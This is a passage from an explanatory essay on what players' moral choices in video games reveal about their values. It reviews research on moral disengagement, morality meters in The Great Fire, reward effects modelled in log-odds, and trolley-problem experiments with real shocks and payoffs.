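| Advantageous comparison | The enemy has done something much worse |
| Attribution of blame | A voice-over declares that the victims deserved it |
| Displacement of responsibility | The player is following orders |
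| Diffusion of responsibility | The rest of the squad is shooting too |
| Distortion of consequences | The victims are too far away to be seen suffering |
| Dehumanization | The enemies are monsters, or all look alike |

The media psychologist Christoph Klimmt and his colleagues added a ninth, in which players remind themselves that it's just a game.

Knowing that violence is fictional does not prevent all discomfort. *Game Violence and Moral Distress* (Wagener and Melzer, 2024), an online experiment with 313 people, found that watching a violent game clip or reading a violent text caused more moral distress than watching a nonviolent video. These participants were not playing, though, and players have more to feel responsible for.

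*It's Okay to Shoot a Character* (Hartmann and Vorderer, 2010) tested several of the cues in two experiments. In the first, participants who already knew the game felt less guilty and enjoyed it more. Whether their opponents looked human or deserved blame made no difference, although Hartmann reports an effect of blame in a later summary.

The second experiment used a modified level of the shooter Operation Flashpoint. All participants first watched a film of paramilitaries murdering innocent people in a torture camp. They then played, by random assignment, either a United Nations soldier attacking the camp or a paramilitary defending it. The defenders felt guiltier. Participants also felt less guilty when they perceived less mayhem or regarded the situation as "just a game" or "just an experiment". A distorted portrayal of the consequences, also a cue under the theory, did not reduce guilt.

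Hartmann, Toz and Brandon (2010) reanalysed these data and found that the unjustified role troubled empathetic players most. They also ran an experiment in which participants shot either strangers or characters whose name, job, family status and tastes they knew. Participants felt guiltier about shooting the characters they knew about, and this effect was again strongest among empathetic participants.

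Other researchers have since confirmed that playing an unjustified role produces guilt. In *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt*, Huang-Isherwood and Peña (2021) assigned 179 participants, 85% of them women, to play police officers or gang members. Those who shot at police as gang members felt guiltier than those who shot at gang members as police.

### Are the excuses really excuses?

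Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2019), in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, disputes that these players are disengaging from their morals, because Bandura was describing people who do something wrong and persuade themselves that it is right. A propagandist who calls human beings vermin is misrepresenting them, but the zombies in the shooter Left 4 Dead really are mindless killers within its story, so a player who shoots them has nothing to excuse. Similarly, the soldier who attacks the torture camp is rescuing its prisoners. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen concludes that most violent games appeal to players' morals by giving them a just cause.

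The two sides use different parts of the model to explain why players feel less guilty. If Hartmann is right, the cues lower w, so players give less weight to a harm they would normally condemn. If Kjeldgaard-Christiansen is right, a just cause changes the moral difference, because killing a torturer to free his victims is less wrong than killing an innocent person. A low w would hide players' morals from an analyst, whereas a change in the moral difference would mean they were applying their morals to the facts of the story.

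Cues that don't change those facts help to separate the two explanations. Calling the situation "just a game" doesn't make anyone in the story less innocent, and neither does having played the game before. Players felt less guilt in both cases, which suggests that w can fall. The evidence on "just a game" is weaker if players who felt little guilt were also more likely to describe the situation that way. The difference between the camp's attackers and defenders fits Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's explanation as well as Hartmann's, so it cannot show that players had switched off their morals.

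Hartmann offers other reasons why players may feel no guilt. Experienced players may come to recognise instantly that nothing is real, or concentrate so hard on the action that they see characters only as targets. Some may enjoy doing something that feels wrong because they know it doesn't matter. However, the experiments on guilt measured feelings rather than choices, and participants had no peaceful way to complete their task.

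Daniel Shafer, a media researcher at Baylor University, randomly assigned students to play one of three game scenes. Depending on the scene, they could choose to shoot civilians in an airport, blow up a town or kidnap a baby whose blood could cure a disease. After about 15 minutes of play, they wrote two or three sentences explaining what they had done. Shafer classed 41 of the 83 players he analysed as morally engaged because they said they had done the right thing. The other 42 gave reasons that he counted as moral disengagement, most often that it was just a game.

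| Reason the player gave | Good choice | Evil choice |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right thing to do | 34 | 7 |
| A disengaged reason | 15 | 27 |

The odds of making a good choice were almost nine times as high among morally engaged players. This link is partly built into the method, because someone who has just blown up a town will find it hard to write that it was right. Shafer acknowledges that the players may have thought of their reasons only when he asked for them. The study therefore can't show that thinking "it's just a game" causes people to choose evil.

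Players enjoyed the good and evil choices about equally, rating them 5.4 and 5.6 out of 10 on average, so enjoyment ratings would not help an analyst tell who had set their morals aside.

### Playing a better self

Morally good choices can mislead too, because some players act as the person they would like to be. Consalvo, Busch and Jong interviewed about two dozen players in 2012 for *Playing a better me* (2016), and they describe them as rehearsing their ethos, or moral character, through game choices. They also found that a game's length, characters and save system can push players towards acts that don't match their beliefs. For instance, a player can try being generous, then reload an earlier save if she dislikes the result.

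Other research gives the idea some support. First Person Scholar's *Moral-Making Through Gameplay* cites a study by Andrew Przybylski and colleagues that found people were more motivated to play when the self they expressed in a game was close to their ideal self. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), in *Narrative video game aesthetics and egocentric ethics*, draws on the philosopher John Dewey to compare such play to how people mentally rehearse possible actions before choosing one. Mike Graham, who analysed 184 hours of gameplay footage and 13 interviews for his doctoral thesis, argues that players form a "Playful Self" that brings together their own lives and their part in the game.

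Players' own reasons seldom fit only one of these accounts. Wright and Denisova describe role-play as deciding on behalf of a character while sympathising with that character's thoughts. Citing earlier research, they report that players feel torn when a game's goals conflict with their convictions, or when gaining an advantage would mean losing a character they have grown fond of. Some don't want to make a character suffer. Players can also object to what they are doing and carry on. Spec Ops: The Line forces players to commit a war crime and later suggests that they stop playing to prevent more atrocities, but Wright and Denisova report that players generally continue.

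Whether a good choice made in this spirit reveals a value depends on whether an aspiration is itself a value. One answer is that it is, because a man who wishes he were more honest, and feels ashamed when he lies, values honesty. His failures show only that he values other things as well. A game may even show his ideals more clearly than daily life, where fear and tiredness get in the way. Coghlan (2025) takes a compatible view of integrity in games, describing it as a continuing effort to balance one's commitments across situations, including when a temporary role conflicts with them. He doesn't require players to behave identically everywhere.

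The opposite answer is that people show what they value by what they give up for it. A player who spares a merchant in a game usually gives up nothing that matters outside it, so she can enjoy feeling merciful without being any more merciful than other people. On this view, her choice shows how she likes to see herself, and only a choice that required a real sacrifice would show whether she values mercy. A strict version is hard to accept, because it would mean that someone who has never had to give up anything to be honest has shown no sign of valuing honesty.

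Under both answers, a person can sincerely hold an ideal and still not act on it when honesty costs money. Suppose two players treat a game merchant fully as a person (w = 1), with moral differences of 4 and 2, and no reward, role or other motive affects the choice. With randomness set to 1, they spare him 98% and 88% of the time. Later each finds a wallet and judges keeping it to be as wrong as robbing the merchant, but having to give up the money lowers the log-odds of returning it by 3. The first player returns the wallet 73% of the time and the second only 27%. The game choices put the two in the right order but make them look almost equally honest. If the second player had spared the merchant only because she was playing a saint, even the order could have been wrong.

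## How points, rewards and morality meters change choices

Someone who returns a lost wallet gives up the money in it, but games often reward players for doing good. When designers attach a reward to a moral option, a player who wants the reward has a reason to choose that option whatever she thinks of it morally. The model includes this incentive as the reward difference, which can make an indifferent player look kind or a kind player look callous.

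### What games give for good and evil choices

Money is the simplest reward. In The Great Fire, a game that researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney built to study moral choices, the player can steal a sleeping man's wallet. Many commercial games also keep score with a morality meter, which moves towards good or evil with each choice. Heron and Belford (2014), in *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?*, explain that late in a game, powers, equipment and dialogue often require a high enough score at one end of the meter. They cite Mass Effect 2 as an example, and note that earlier choices also lock off options in the superhero game inFamous. In the Fable series, the character's appearance reflects the player's conduct.

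The approval of other characters can be a reward too. Wright and Denisova describe how the fantasy game Dragon Age: Origins shows players the approval points they gain or lose with each companion. One of their interviewees was torn over whether to shoot an android in Detroit: Become Human, but was sure about wanting to be friends with the detective Hank, who would have disapproved of the shooting. Hank's friendship is a reward from the game, but a player who wants it is already treating him a little like a person.

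Players may choose options they would otherwise avoid to earn achievements or see new scenes. Another interviewee described making choices they disagreed with to reach a different ending.

Heron and Belford observe that designers usually balance the good and evil paths, so that each gives about the same rewards by the end. But a player who mixes the two may never score high enough on either to unlock the best powers. Suppose one player would choose the good option in 90% of scenes if no rewards depended on it, and another in 60%. If both want the strongest good powers, both may choose it every time, and the telemetry will not show the difference between them.

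When a game rewards consistency, finding that a player's choices in one half predict those in the other is also weaker evidence of what she values. A player who decides in the first hour which powers she wants will pass that check, but her 20 merciful acts may reflect only that one decision. Locked dialogue is another problem, because a player who lacks the points for a merciful reply has not refused to give it.

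A game's own morality score is an unreliable measure of a player's character. Heron and Belford point out that software cannot detect intentions, so designers score outcomes instead. In Fallout: New Vegas, killing raiders called Fiends moves a player towards good, even if the player just enjoys killing. Heron once saved the wrong person in The Walking Dead because he misread the controls under time pressure, and he had no way to indicate that he had panicked. The 1980s game Alter Ego had players choose a mood with each action, so they could do the same thing mischievously or maliciously. Heron and Belford know of no later game that has attempted quite the same.

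### Separating the reward from other motives

Suppose 80% of players spare the merchant on the forest road, and sparing him earns a reward worth one unit in the model, with randomness set to 1. The odds of sparing him are 80 to 20, or 4, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. The reward accounts for 1 of this, which leaves 0.39 for everything else, including players' morals, their roles and their interest in the story. Log-odds of 0.39 correspond to odds of about 1.5, so about 60% of players would spare him without the reward.

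The calculation works only if the analyst knows what the reward is worth to players, and the analyst can't infer that from the 80%. One unit is whatever raises the log-odds by 1, which might be ten gold coins for a new character and 1,000 for a rich one.

| Assumed value of the reward | Log-odds left for everything else | Share who would spare him without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 60% |
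| 2 | −0.61 | 35% |

All three rows fit the telemetry equally well, however many players it covers. In the first row, players don't care about the reward, and in the last, most would rob the merchant if there were no reward for mercy.

The studio has to vary the reward to tell them apart, for example by randomly giving half the players a version in which sparing the merchant earns nothing. If 80% of those players still spare him, the reward made no difference. If the share falls to 60%, the reward was worth about one unit of log-odds.

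Even a random test that removes the reward from the comparison cannot show whether the remaining 0.39 comes from concern for the merchant or from playing a knight. The 60% is also only approximate when players differ. If half of them spare the merchant 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the overall share is still 80%, but without the reward it would fall to 64% rather than 60%.

Players also have to know about or expect a reward for it to affect their choice. One of Wright and Denisova's survey respondents described helping characters without knowing what the reward would be. That may not be pure kindness, because games usually reward good deeds and experienced players may expect this. Heron and Belford say that in games that favour one path, players can usually guess which from the conventions of the setting. A fair test therefore has to tell players that there will be no reward, not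 just omit it.

### The morality-meter experiment

Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment, but varied a score rather than money or powers. According to the abstract of *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games*, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality*, they compared three versions of a morality meter with a version of The Great Fire that had no meter.

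The player controls Frankie, an usher at a small-town Australian cinema in the 1940s, who has to deal with a murderous psychopath called Harry. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) describes the game's eight main choices. The first, whether to eat a free sausage, is for practice. Frankie can then steal a wallet from the sleeping Mick, kick a harmless dog, call heads or tails, and trip a man called Andy to take his wallet. In the two sacrificial dilemmas that follow, Frankie can pull a lever so that one child dies instead of three, and can kick away a chair, hanging Frankie's boss, Mr Feros, to save three strangers from an explosion. Finally, Frankie can shoot the captured Harry or hand him over to the police.

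With the meter on, each option after the practice choice is labeled "+15 Good" or "+15 Evil". The intuitive version puts the good label on the option that most people immediately find right. The counter-intuitive version reverses the labels, so kicking the dog earns 15 good points. Players get nothing in exchange for the points in either version.

In a study by Formosa and colleagues, 42 students played without a meter. Most chose the intuitive option in every scene except the hanging, where they split evenly. Another 89 people played with either the intuitive or the counter-intuitive meter, and those with the intuitive meter made more intuitive choices overall. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.001).

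*The Great Fire* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023), a conference summary of the project, reports that players chose the plainly moral option even when the meter favoured the other one. In morally ambiguous scenes, they tended to follow the meter if it had matched their intuitions earlier in the game. They largely ignored a meter that consistently favoured the wrong option, except when little was at stake. In a follow-up, each option showed the percentage of earlier players who had chosen it, and players again followed the majority mainly when the choice was ambiguous.

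According to Kotaku Australia, Ryan roughly estimated on a podcast that, under the right conditions, a meter could move a trolley problem from a 50/50 choice to about 70/30. This is a large change for a label that gives players nothing else. In the model, the change corresponds to 0.85 units, nearly as much as the reward in the merchant example.

A push of the same size would be much harder to detect in a clear-cut scene. Suppose 10% of players steal Mick's wallet when there is no meter. Lowering the log-odds of honesty by 0.85 would raise that to about 21%. With some 44 players in each version, that is only four or five more thefts, which the study could easily miss. Players may therefore seem to ignore the meter in clear cases partly because the same push changes too few choices there for the study to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the counter-intuitive meter also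 had less influence overall, which suggests that players judged whether to trust it.

In a Macquarie University article republished by Neuroscience News, Ryan said that calling theft good did not change players' response, although about 10% would always steal. Thwaites (2023) makes a stronger claim in *Good vs evil*, also written for the university, that about 10% of people "will do anything to win". Stealing a wallet is weak evidence of that. In the companion interviews, one player took Mick's money because the story might have been boring otherwise, and another because Mick shouldn't have been sleeping with his money out.

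### Following, ignoring and resenting the meter

A player may treat a meter as advice about what is right, which changes the moral difference between the options, or as a score to raise, which makes it a reward. The coin toss helps separate these because neither heads nor tails is morally better. Players of both versions often talked about the meter as a score when they discussed the toss. One player followed the meter on the toss because they had no preference, while another picked the option labelled evil for fun.

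After the game, Formosa and colleagues interviewed 25 students, 12 who had played with the intuitive meter and 13 who had played with the counter-intuitive one. They sorted the students' comments about the meter into four themes.

| Theme | Intuitive meter | Counter-intuitive meter |
|---|---|---|
| Treating it as a moral guide | 32.6% | 11.5% |
| Treating it as a score | 18.5% | 41.6% |
| Indifference to it | 26.1% | 23.9% |
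| Rejecting it | 22.8% | 23.0% |

These are shares of coded remarks, not of players, so a talkative student counts for more than a quiet one. It still makes sense that players whose meter matched their intuitions tended to treat it as advice, while those with the perverse meter more often treated it as a game within the game.

Among those who followed the meter, one player always took the option labelled good, even when that meant kicking the dog. Another had 75 points of good by the hanging scene and saw that killing Mr Feros would lose 15 points, while sparing him would bring the score to 90. The telemetry records sparing Mr Feros as a deontological choice, but this player was thinking about getting close to 100.

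Other players hardly noticed the meter because they were absorbed in the story. Some resented it. One hated receiving points for a moral choice, and several found the labels too simple. A self-described consequentialist saw that hanging Mr Feros was labelled evil, decided it was evil only by Kant's standards, and ignored the label on principle.

Players may not accurately report how the meter influenced them. Kotaku Australia reports that changes to the meter affected behaviour even when players said they had ignored it. Interviews can therefore suggest what a score means to players, but the random comparison is better evidence of whether it changed what they did.

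### What turning down a reward reveals

The Great Fire is evidence that moral choices in games reflect more than the rewards designers attach to them. In the counter-intuitive version, stealing Mick's wallet earned money and points of good, but most players did not steal it. One player with that version refused to take money because they believed stealing was always wrong. Another, whose meter labelled the theft evil, thought Mick was homeless and felt it would be wrong to steal from him, even though the money would have been useful.

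An analyst learns more about a player who turns down a reward than about one who accepts it. Suppose half the players care about the merchant, which adds 2 to their log-odds of sparing him, and the other half don't. Randomness is 1, and the only other influence is a reward worth one unit.

| What the game rewards | Caring players who spare him | Indifferent players who spare him | Share of sparers who care |
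|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing him | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Robbing him | 73% | 27% | 73% |

When the game rewards sparing the merchant, most players spare him, so that choice hardly changes the analyst's estimate that half of players care about him. When the game rewards robbing him, most of the indifferent players do so, and those who spare him are much more likely to care about him. Robbing him when the game rewards mercy is also informative, because only 15% of the players who do that care about him.

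Participants in *Health Promotion in Popular Web-Based Community Games Among Young People* made a similar point about badges, which players of these games like to collect. Some said health campaigns would attract few players without rewards, while others worried that many would come just for the badge. One suggested that people who attend with nothing to win are the most sincerely motivated. These comments describe the selection calculated in the table, though they are opinions and not measurements.

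However, the table is based on the assumption that caring is the only reason to turn down a reward. A player who wants to see what the merchant does next, or who is playing a knight, may also have an extra 2 in her log-odds and will spare him just as often. Refusing a reward shows that some other motive outweighed it, but not that the motive was moral. For example, the journalist John Walker played Knights of the Old Republic as an evil character. Heron and Belford note that the good path in this game has many more rewards than the evil one. Walker therefore gave up rewards by being cruel, and he did it for the sake of the role.

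Players may also refuse to do harm because they fear the consequences, which can look like principle. Some players of The Great Fire refused to steal because Frankie might lose the job if anyone found out, and one left the dog alone because it might bite. These players expected the harmful option to leave them worse off, so they weren't giving up a better outcome by refusing it.

In the interviews about The Great Fire, players explained their choices by morality more often than by self-interest. Of the coded reasons, 39% were moral, 11% were self-interested and 8% concerned the story or the character. One player said that making the story more interesting mattered most. The self-interested share includes reasons for eating the free sausage, where nothing moral was at stake, so it probably overstates how often self-interest competed with morality. But these players, like those in the Detroit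 interviews, may have made themselves sound more principled than they were.

The size of the reward also matters. A few coins mean a lot early in a game and almost nothing once a player is rich. A player who turns down a small reward shows only that her other motives outweigh it. Researchers would learn more by raising the payment for a robbery in steps and recording the amount at which each player agrees to commit it.

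### Experiments that vary the payoff

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the in-game money, powers or story content attached to moral options and then measured how choices changed. Iten and her colleagues included rewards for helping in their experiments, but they mainly studied how people behaved afterwards.

Studies outside story games show what such an experiment could reveal. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, participants judged 21 versions of a wartime dilemma in which saving soldiers meant that other people would die. When fewer people had to die for each soldier who could be saved, participants wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers. Six versions allowed only the two extreme answers, and in those, too, more people made the utilitarian choice when it required fewer deaths per soldier saved. A single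 version would have produced only one percentage, which could not have shown how firmly people held their view. However, the incentives were imaginary lives, and people may treat gold or new powers differently.

Repeated rewards may also change what players think is right. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes people learning in this way. In one of its experiments, with 834 participants, weighing costs and benefits led to good outcomes for one group, while following moral rules did so for the other. Participants then answered questions about their moral convictions and divided £200 between pairs of charities. If a game keeps rewarding mercy, a player's choices near the end may partly reflect what she has learned from the game, and removing the reward at that point would not restore her original values.

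A reward can also come from another player who returns a favour. *The Morality Game* (2026) describes an online platform on which people make choices that affect payoffs to real counterparts, with no set objective. The researcher sets the probability that a participant will meet the same counterpart in the next round, and participants can see it. Someone who is generous only when another meeting is likely may be trying to secure future cooperation, so comparing choices at high and low probabilities would help separate generosity from strategy.

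*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* uses a task with real money and pain. In every trial, participants choose between earning more money for themselves and preventing electric shocks. In half the trials they believe a stranger receives the shocks, and in the other half they receive the shocks themselves. They know that one randomly selected trial will be carried out. If someone demands more money to shock a stranger than to take the same shocks herself, the difference gives a monetary measure of her concern for others, which no record of game gold can provide.

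## Whether imagined choices predict choices that really hurt someone

The victims in a written trolley dilemma are imaginary, like the merchant on the forest road. Psychologists have compared choices in such dilemmas with choices that participants believed would give someone an electric shock or cost them money. The imagined versions in these experiments are written scenarios, not games, so game rewards and roles don't affect the results. The experiments instead test whether choices about imaginary victims predict choices about real ones, which any inference from a game choice to a player's conduct has to assume.

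### Five mice or one

Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version of the switch dilemma at Ghent University in Belgium. Students first read ten hypothetical dilemmas online and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. They also answered questionnaires about traits such as empathy and psychopathy. One to two weeks later, each student came alone to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse, and then started the timer.

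The machine never delivered a shock, which the students learned once the time was up. Of the 208 who had answered the questionnaires, 15 did not turn up and one withdrew after hearing what the experiment involved, so 192 made the choice. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

Among the students who only imagined the mice, 34% made the deontological choice not to press the button, compared with 16% of those in the laboratory (p = 0.017). In the model, the log-odds of pressing rise from 0.66 in the imagined version to 1.66 in the laboratory, a shift about as large as the one the reward for mercy produced in the merchant example.

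Bostyn et al. also tested whether students' traits and their answers to the ten dilemmas predicted their individual choices. Among the students who imagined the mice, each extra point of approval for sacrifice in the dilemmas multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 (p = 0.030). Among those who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant (p = 0.406). None of the traits predicted the real choice either, although students with higher psychopathy scores had approved more of sacrifice in the dilemmas. Bostyn et al. concluded that research with hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

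The ratings did predict how the students experienced the choice. On seven-point scales, each extra point of approval went with 0.60 points less doubt and 0.70 points less discomfort, and students who approved more of sacrifice pressed the button sooner. Their ratings evidently reflected something about their values, even if it didn't show in what they chose.

### Why more students pressed the button

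The shift towards utilitarian choices, which virtual-reality experiments have also found, is hard to reconcile with the dual-process theory, the leading theory of these dilemmas. It holds that people refuse to harm one to save many mainly because the harmful act provokes an emotional reaction. Live animals should provoke a stronger reaction than a written description of them, and so produce more refusals. Bostyn et al. infer that the students who pressed the button were genuinely concerned for the greater good.

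Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that a choice doesn't show what kind of reasoning led to it. They point to a simpler explanation, response bias, in which people decide the same way in both settings but are readier to act in one. A button, a running clock and an experimenter in the room could all have made students readier to press. The scoring may matter too, because a student who froze for 20 seconds counted as making a deontological choice.

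In the model, response bias adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so students' moral views should predict the real choice about as well as the imagined one. If real mice matter more to people (a higher w), moral views should influence the real choice more and therefore predict it better. The estimate is instead lower for real mice (1.35) than for imagined ones (2.14), but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either explanation.

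### How much the missing link shows

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that Bostyn et al. had not tested whether the two odds ratios differed from each other. One result can reach statistical significance and another fall just short of it even when the two are nearly the same. Evans and Brandt ran the test and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). They also calculated that the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

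A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 2.74 around the real-choice odds ratio of 1.35. That range is consistent with no link at all, but also with a stronger link than the one for imagined mice.

Much of this uncertainty arises because only about 31 of the 192 students left the button alone. A sample of 192 people who split 84 to 16 provides about as much information for estimating such a link as 103 who split evenly. A real link is also hard to notice, as in game scenes where nearly all players choose the same way. An odds ratio of 2.14 would raise the chance of pressing from 84% for a typical student to only 92% for one whose rating is a point higher. The ratings may have predicted discomfort but not choice partly because students' discomfort varied a good deal while their choices hardly varied.

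In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to their critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the experiment was too small for Evans and Brandt's test. But they maintain that the laboratory group alone was large enough to reveal a link, with a 97% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14. The uncertainty in the published estimate suggests that the chance was only about 56%. The 97% figure may assume that students' ratings varied more than they did.

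Bostyn et al. also reported a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favour of no link, meaning the data were 5.61 times as probable if there was no link as under the alternative hypothesis they had specified. That hypothesis put half of its probability on very large effects, with odds ratios above about 6.8 or below about 1/6.8. Data can easily be evidence against links that strong without being evidence against a weak one. If the alternative instead puts most of its probability on odds ratios between 0.6 and 1.65, the Bayes factor falls to roughly 1.4, which is hardly evidence.

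Plunkett and Greene (2019) scored the same data differently. The students had also rated how appropriate it would be to refuse the sacrifice, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted this from the rating for making it, because a real choice is between the two options. The odds ratio for the combined score was 1.56, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.077), and the Bayes factor was 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way. Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction discards information, since a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds both appalling. They also warn against relying on results that narrowly miss significance. That warning is fair, but the original result can't establish that there is no link when a reasonable change in scoring alters it this much.

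The students who imagined the mice did so just after rating the ten dilemmas, while the other group had a gap of one to two weeks. People may answer more consistently within one sitting, so the shorter gap could partly explain the stronger link for imagined mice.

Another objection, raised by Colman, Gold and Pulford in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, is that the students may not have believed in the shocks. At the debriefing, 12 students said they had been completely certain that no shock would come, and the average certainty was 55%. Many were therefore making a choice about a shock they thought was only possible, so their choices were somewhere between hypothetical and consequential. Still, the average discomfort was 5.34 out of 7, and Bostyn and Roets note that excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results.

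Bostyn and Roets call their experiment important but "far from conclusive", and say they never meant to call for an end to trolley dilemmas. They agree with other commentators that hypothetical answers are useful for studying how people judge one another, whether or not they predict behaviour. Bostyn's group published a replication in 2025. Dickinson (2026) cites both experiments in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* and describes the results with mice as mixed.

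### Two people or one

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues have since replaced the mice with people, in two studies with 794 participants in total. The shocks were real this time, and were painful but safe. The team posted a first version of the paper as *Beyond Hypotheticals* in 2024 and published the final version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology in 2025.

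In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes an experiment in which participants first answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas, including a classic trolley problem and one about bombing a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a laboratory where three people working with the researchers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a shock if the participant did nothing. To spare them, the participant had to walk up to the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder. The participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

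The first study varied how physically close participants were to the people who might be shocked, and the second varied those people's gender. Neither factor significantly affected what participants chose.

According to the paper's abstract, the hypothetical answers "moderately predict" real behaviour, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. Both descriptions could fit the same result, because psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 moderate even though it accounts for only 9% of the variation between people. These studies had four times as many participants as the mouse laboratory, so they were much more likely to detect a weak link, and their result makes it more likely that the mouse experiment missed one. But the results may also differ because people think differently about shocking a person than about shocking a mouse.

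The two accounts of the second round are harder to reconcile. According to the abstract, about a third of participants switched, so about two-thirds repeated their first choice, but Bostyn writes that the first decision "told us nothing" about the second. Two invented groups of 100 people show how both can be true.

| First choice | Redirect the shock next time | Do nothing next time |
|---|---|---|
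| Group A: 79 redirected the shock | 62 | 17 |
| Group A: 21 did nothing | 17 | 4 |
| Group B: 50 redirected the shock | 33 | 17 |
| Group B: 50 did nothing | 17 | 33 |

In each group, 34 people switch. In Group A, about 80% redirect the shock the second time whatever they did the first time, so the first choice doesn't help predict the second. In Group B, the first choice is quite informative, because 66% of those who redirected the shock the first time do so again, compared with 34% of those who did nothing. Bostyn's statement is therefore compatible with the switching rate, but if the first choice did not help predict the second at all, one option must have attracted at least two-thirds of participants in each round.

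Participants who switched mostly wanted to spread the pain fairly. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". This person may have made opposite choices in the two rounds because they applied the same value in both. If a game recorded such choices, an analyst comparing players' early and later choices would find no consistency and might conclude that the players had no stable values.

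Other participants gave reasons that don't match the usual labels. Some left the pair to be shocked because they thought it was worse to suffer alone than together. The studies classify this as a deontological choice, although these participants were comparing outcomes, as a utilitarian would. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Some did give the textbook reasons, saying that it is better for one person to be hurt than two, or that they would not actively hurt anyone. So even when the victims are real, researchers need to ask people why they chose as they did.

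### Money on the tracks

Dickinson's Payoff-Trolley game replaces the people on the tracks with bags of money, each standing for another participant's $1 bonus. A trolley will destroy the bags on the main track unless the player pulls a lever to send it down the side track. The 15 scenarios cover every combination of zero, one, three and five bags on each track, except two empty tracks. Participants knew that the researcher would randomly choose which scenarios to carry out and whose decisions to use, and that the person deciding would not lose their own bonus.

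The 301 participants had all answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas for Dickinson four to five years earlier. After that gap, a passing mood or a wish to be consistent is unlikely to explain a match between the two sets of choices.

Dickinson called it an immoral omission to let the trolley destroy the larger number of bags, and an immoral commission to pull the lever when doing so saved nothing or destroyed more. The first label is contentious, because refusing to destroy one person's bonus to save five people's bonuses is the ordinary deontological choice. He classed participants as utilitarian if they minimised the loss in every scenario where the numbers differed.

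He had predicted that people who made immoral choices in the old dilemmas would also make them in the new game, and he tested utilitarian choices the same way. The p-values below are from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

| Choice in the old dilemmas and the new game | Increase in probability | p |
|---|---|---|
| At least one immoral omission | 18 points | 0.035 |
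| At least one immoral commission, counting equal losses | 13 points | 0.072 |
| At least one immoral commission, not counting equal losses | 5 points | not significant |
| Utilitarian in all scenarios with unequal numbers | 13 points | 0.003 |
| Utilitarian in scenarios with bags on both tracks | 7 points | 0.058 |

In the first row, for example, people who had committed an immoral omission in the old dilemmas were 18 percentage points more likely to commit one in the new game. That estimate is shaky because only about 14 of the 301 participants did so in the new game. The result for utilitarian choices in all scenarios is firmer and would remain significant after a standard correction for five tests. But some of these scenarios have an empty track, so the player can save everyone's money. Someone who lets the trolley destroy five bags when the side track is empty may have misread the screen.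 In scenarios with bags on both tracks, which are the real sacrificial dilemmas, the link is about half as large and narrowly misses significance.

None of Dickinson's predictions about personality held. He had expected people with "dark" traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, to make more immoral choices and feel better after the game, and people with "light" traits, such as faith in humanity, to make fewer immoral choices and more utilitarian ones. People with darker traits were, if anything, less likely to commit immoral omissions. As in the mouse experiment, traits that correlated with hypothetical choices did not correlate with real ones in the same way.

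Cognitive reflection, measured with six puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, was a better predictor. In the new game, people who scored higher made fewer immoral choices and more often counted as utilitarian. Dickinson suggests that reflection may explain the link between the old choices and the new ones. But his estimates already compare people with equal reflection scores, so reflection can't be the whole explanation unless the puzzles measure it poorly. And in the old dilemmas, people with higher scores were less likely to count as utilitarian.

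The game's stakes were a dollar per person, and Dickinson acknowledges that the results may not extend to larger stakes. The results agree with earlier work by Dickinson and David Masclet (2019), who found that hypothetical trolley choices predicted antisocial behaviour with real payoffs in a different task.

### When sparing someone costs money

Participants who made choices about mice, people or money bags did not have to give anything up themselves. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) made people choose between their own profit and sparing someone else pain. Colman and colleagues report that participants said they would sacrifice more money to spare others from mild shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Bostyn et al. describe the same result as a greater willingness to harm others for profit in real life.

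In the hypothetical version, neither the pain nor the money is real, so people lose nothing by saying they would give the money up. In the real version, both matter, and the money gained more influence than the pain did. The result therefore doesn't mean that real pain matters less to people than imagined pain. A game removes the victim but may keep some of the profit, since game gold buys things in the game, so the gap between imagined and real generosity can't simply be applied to players.

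Colman and colleagues suggest that calm people misjudge how they will act when agitated, and that this could explain the results of both FeldmanHall's study and the mouse experiment. Bostyn et al. suggest another explanation, that how people want to appear affects their hypothetical answers more than their real choices. Giving up money and refusing to shock a mouse both look good, but so can saving the greater number. This explanation could therefore fit a shift in either direction between hypothetical and real choices, unless researchers establish beforehand which option participants find more flattering.

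### Meals for orphans

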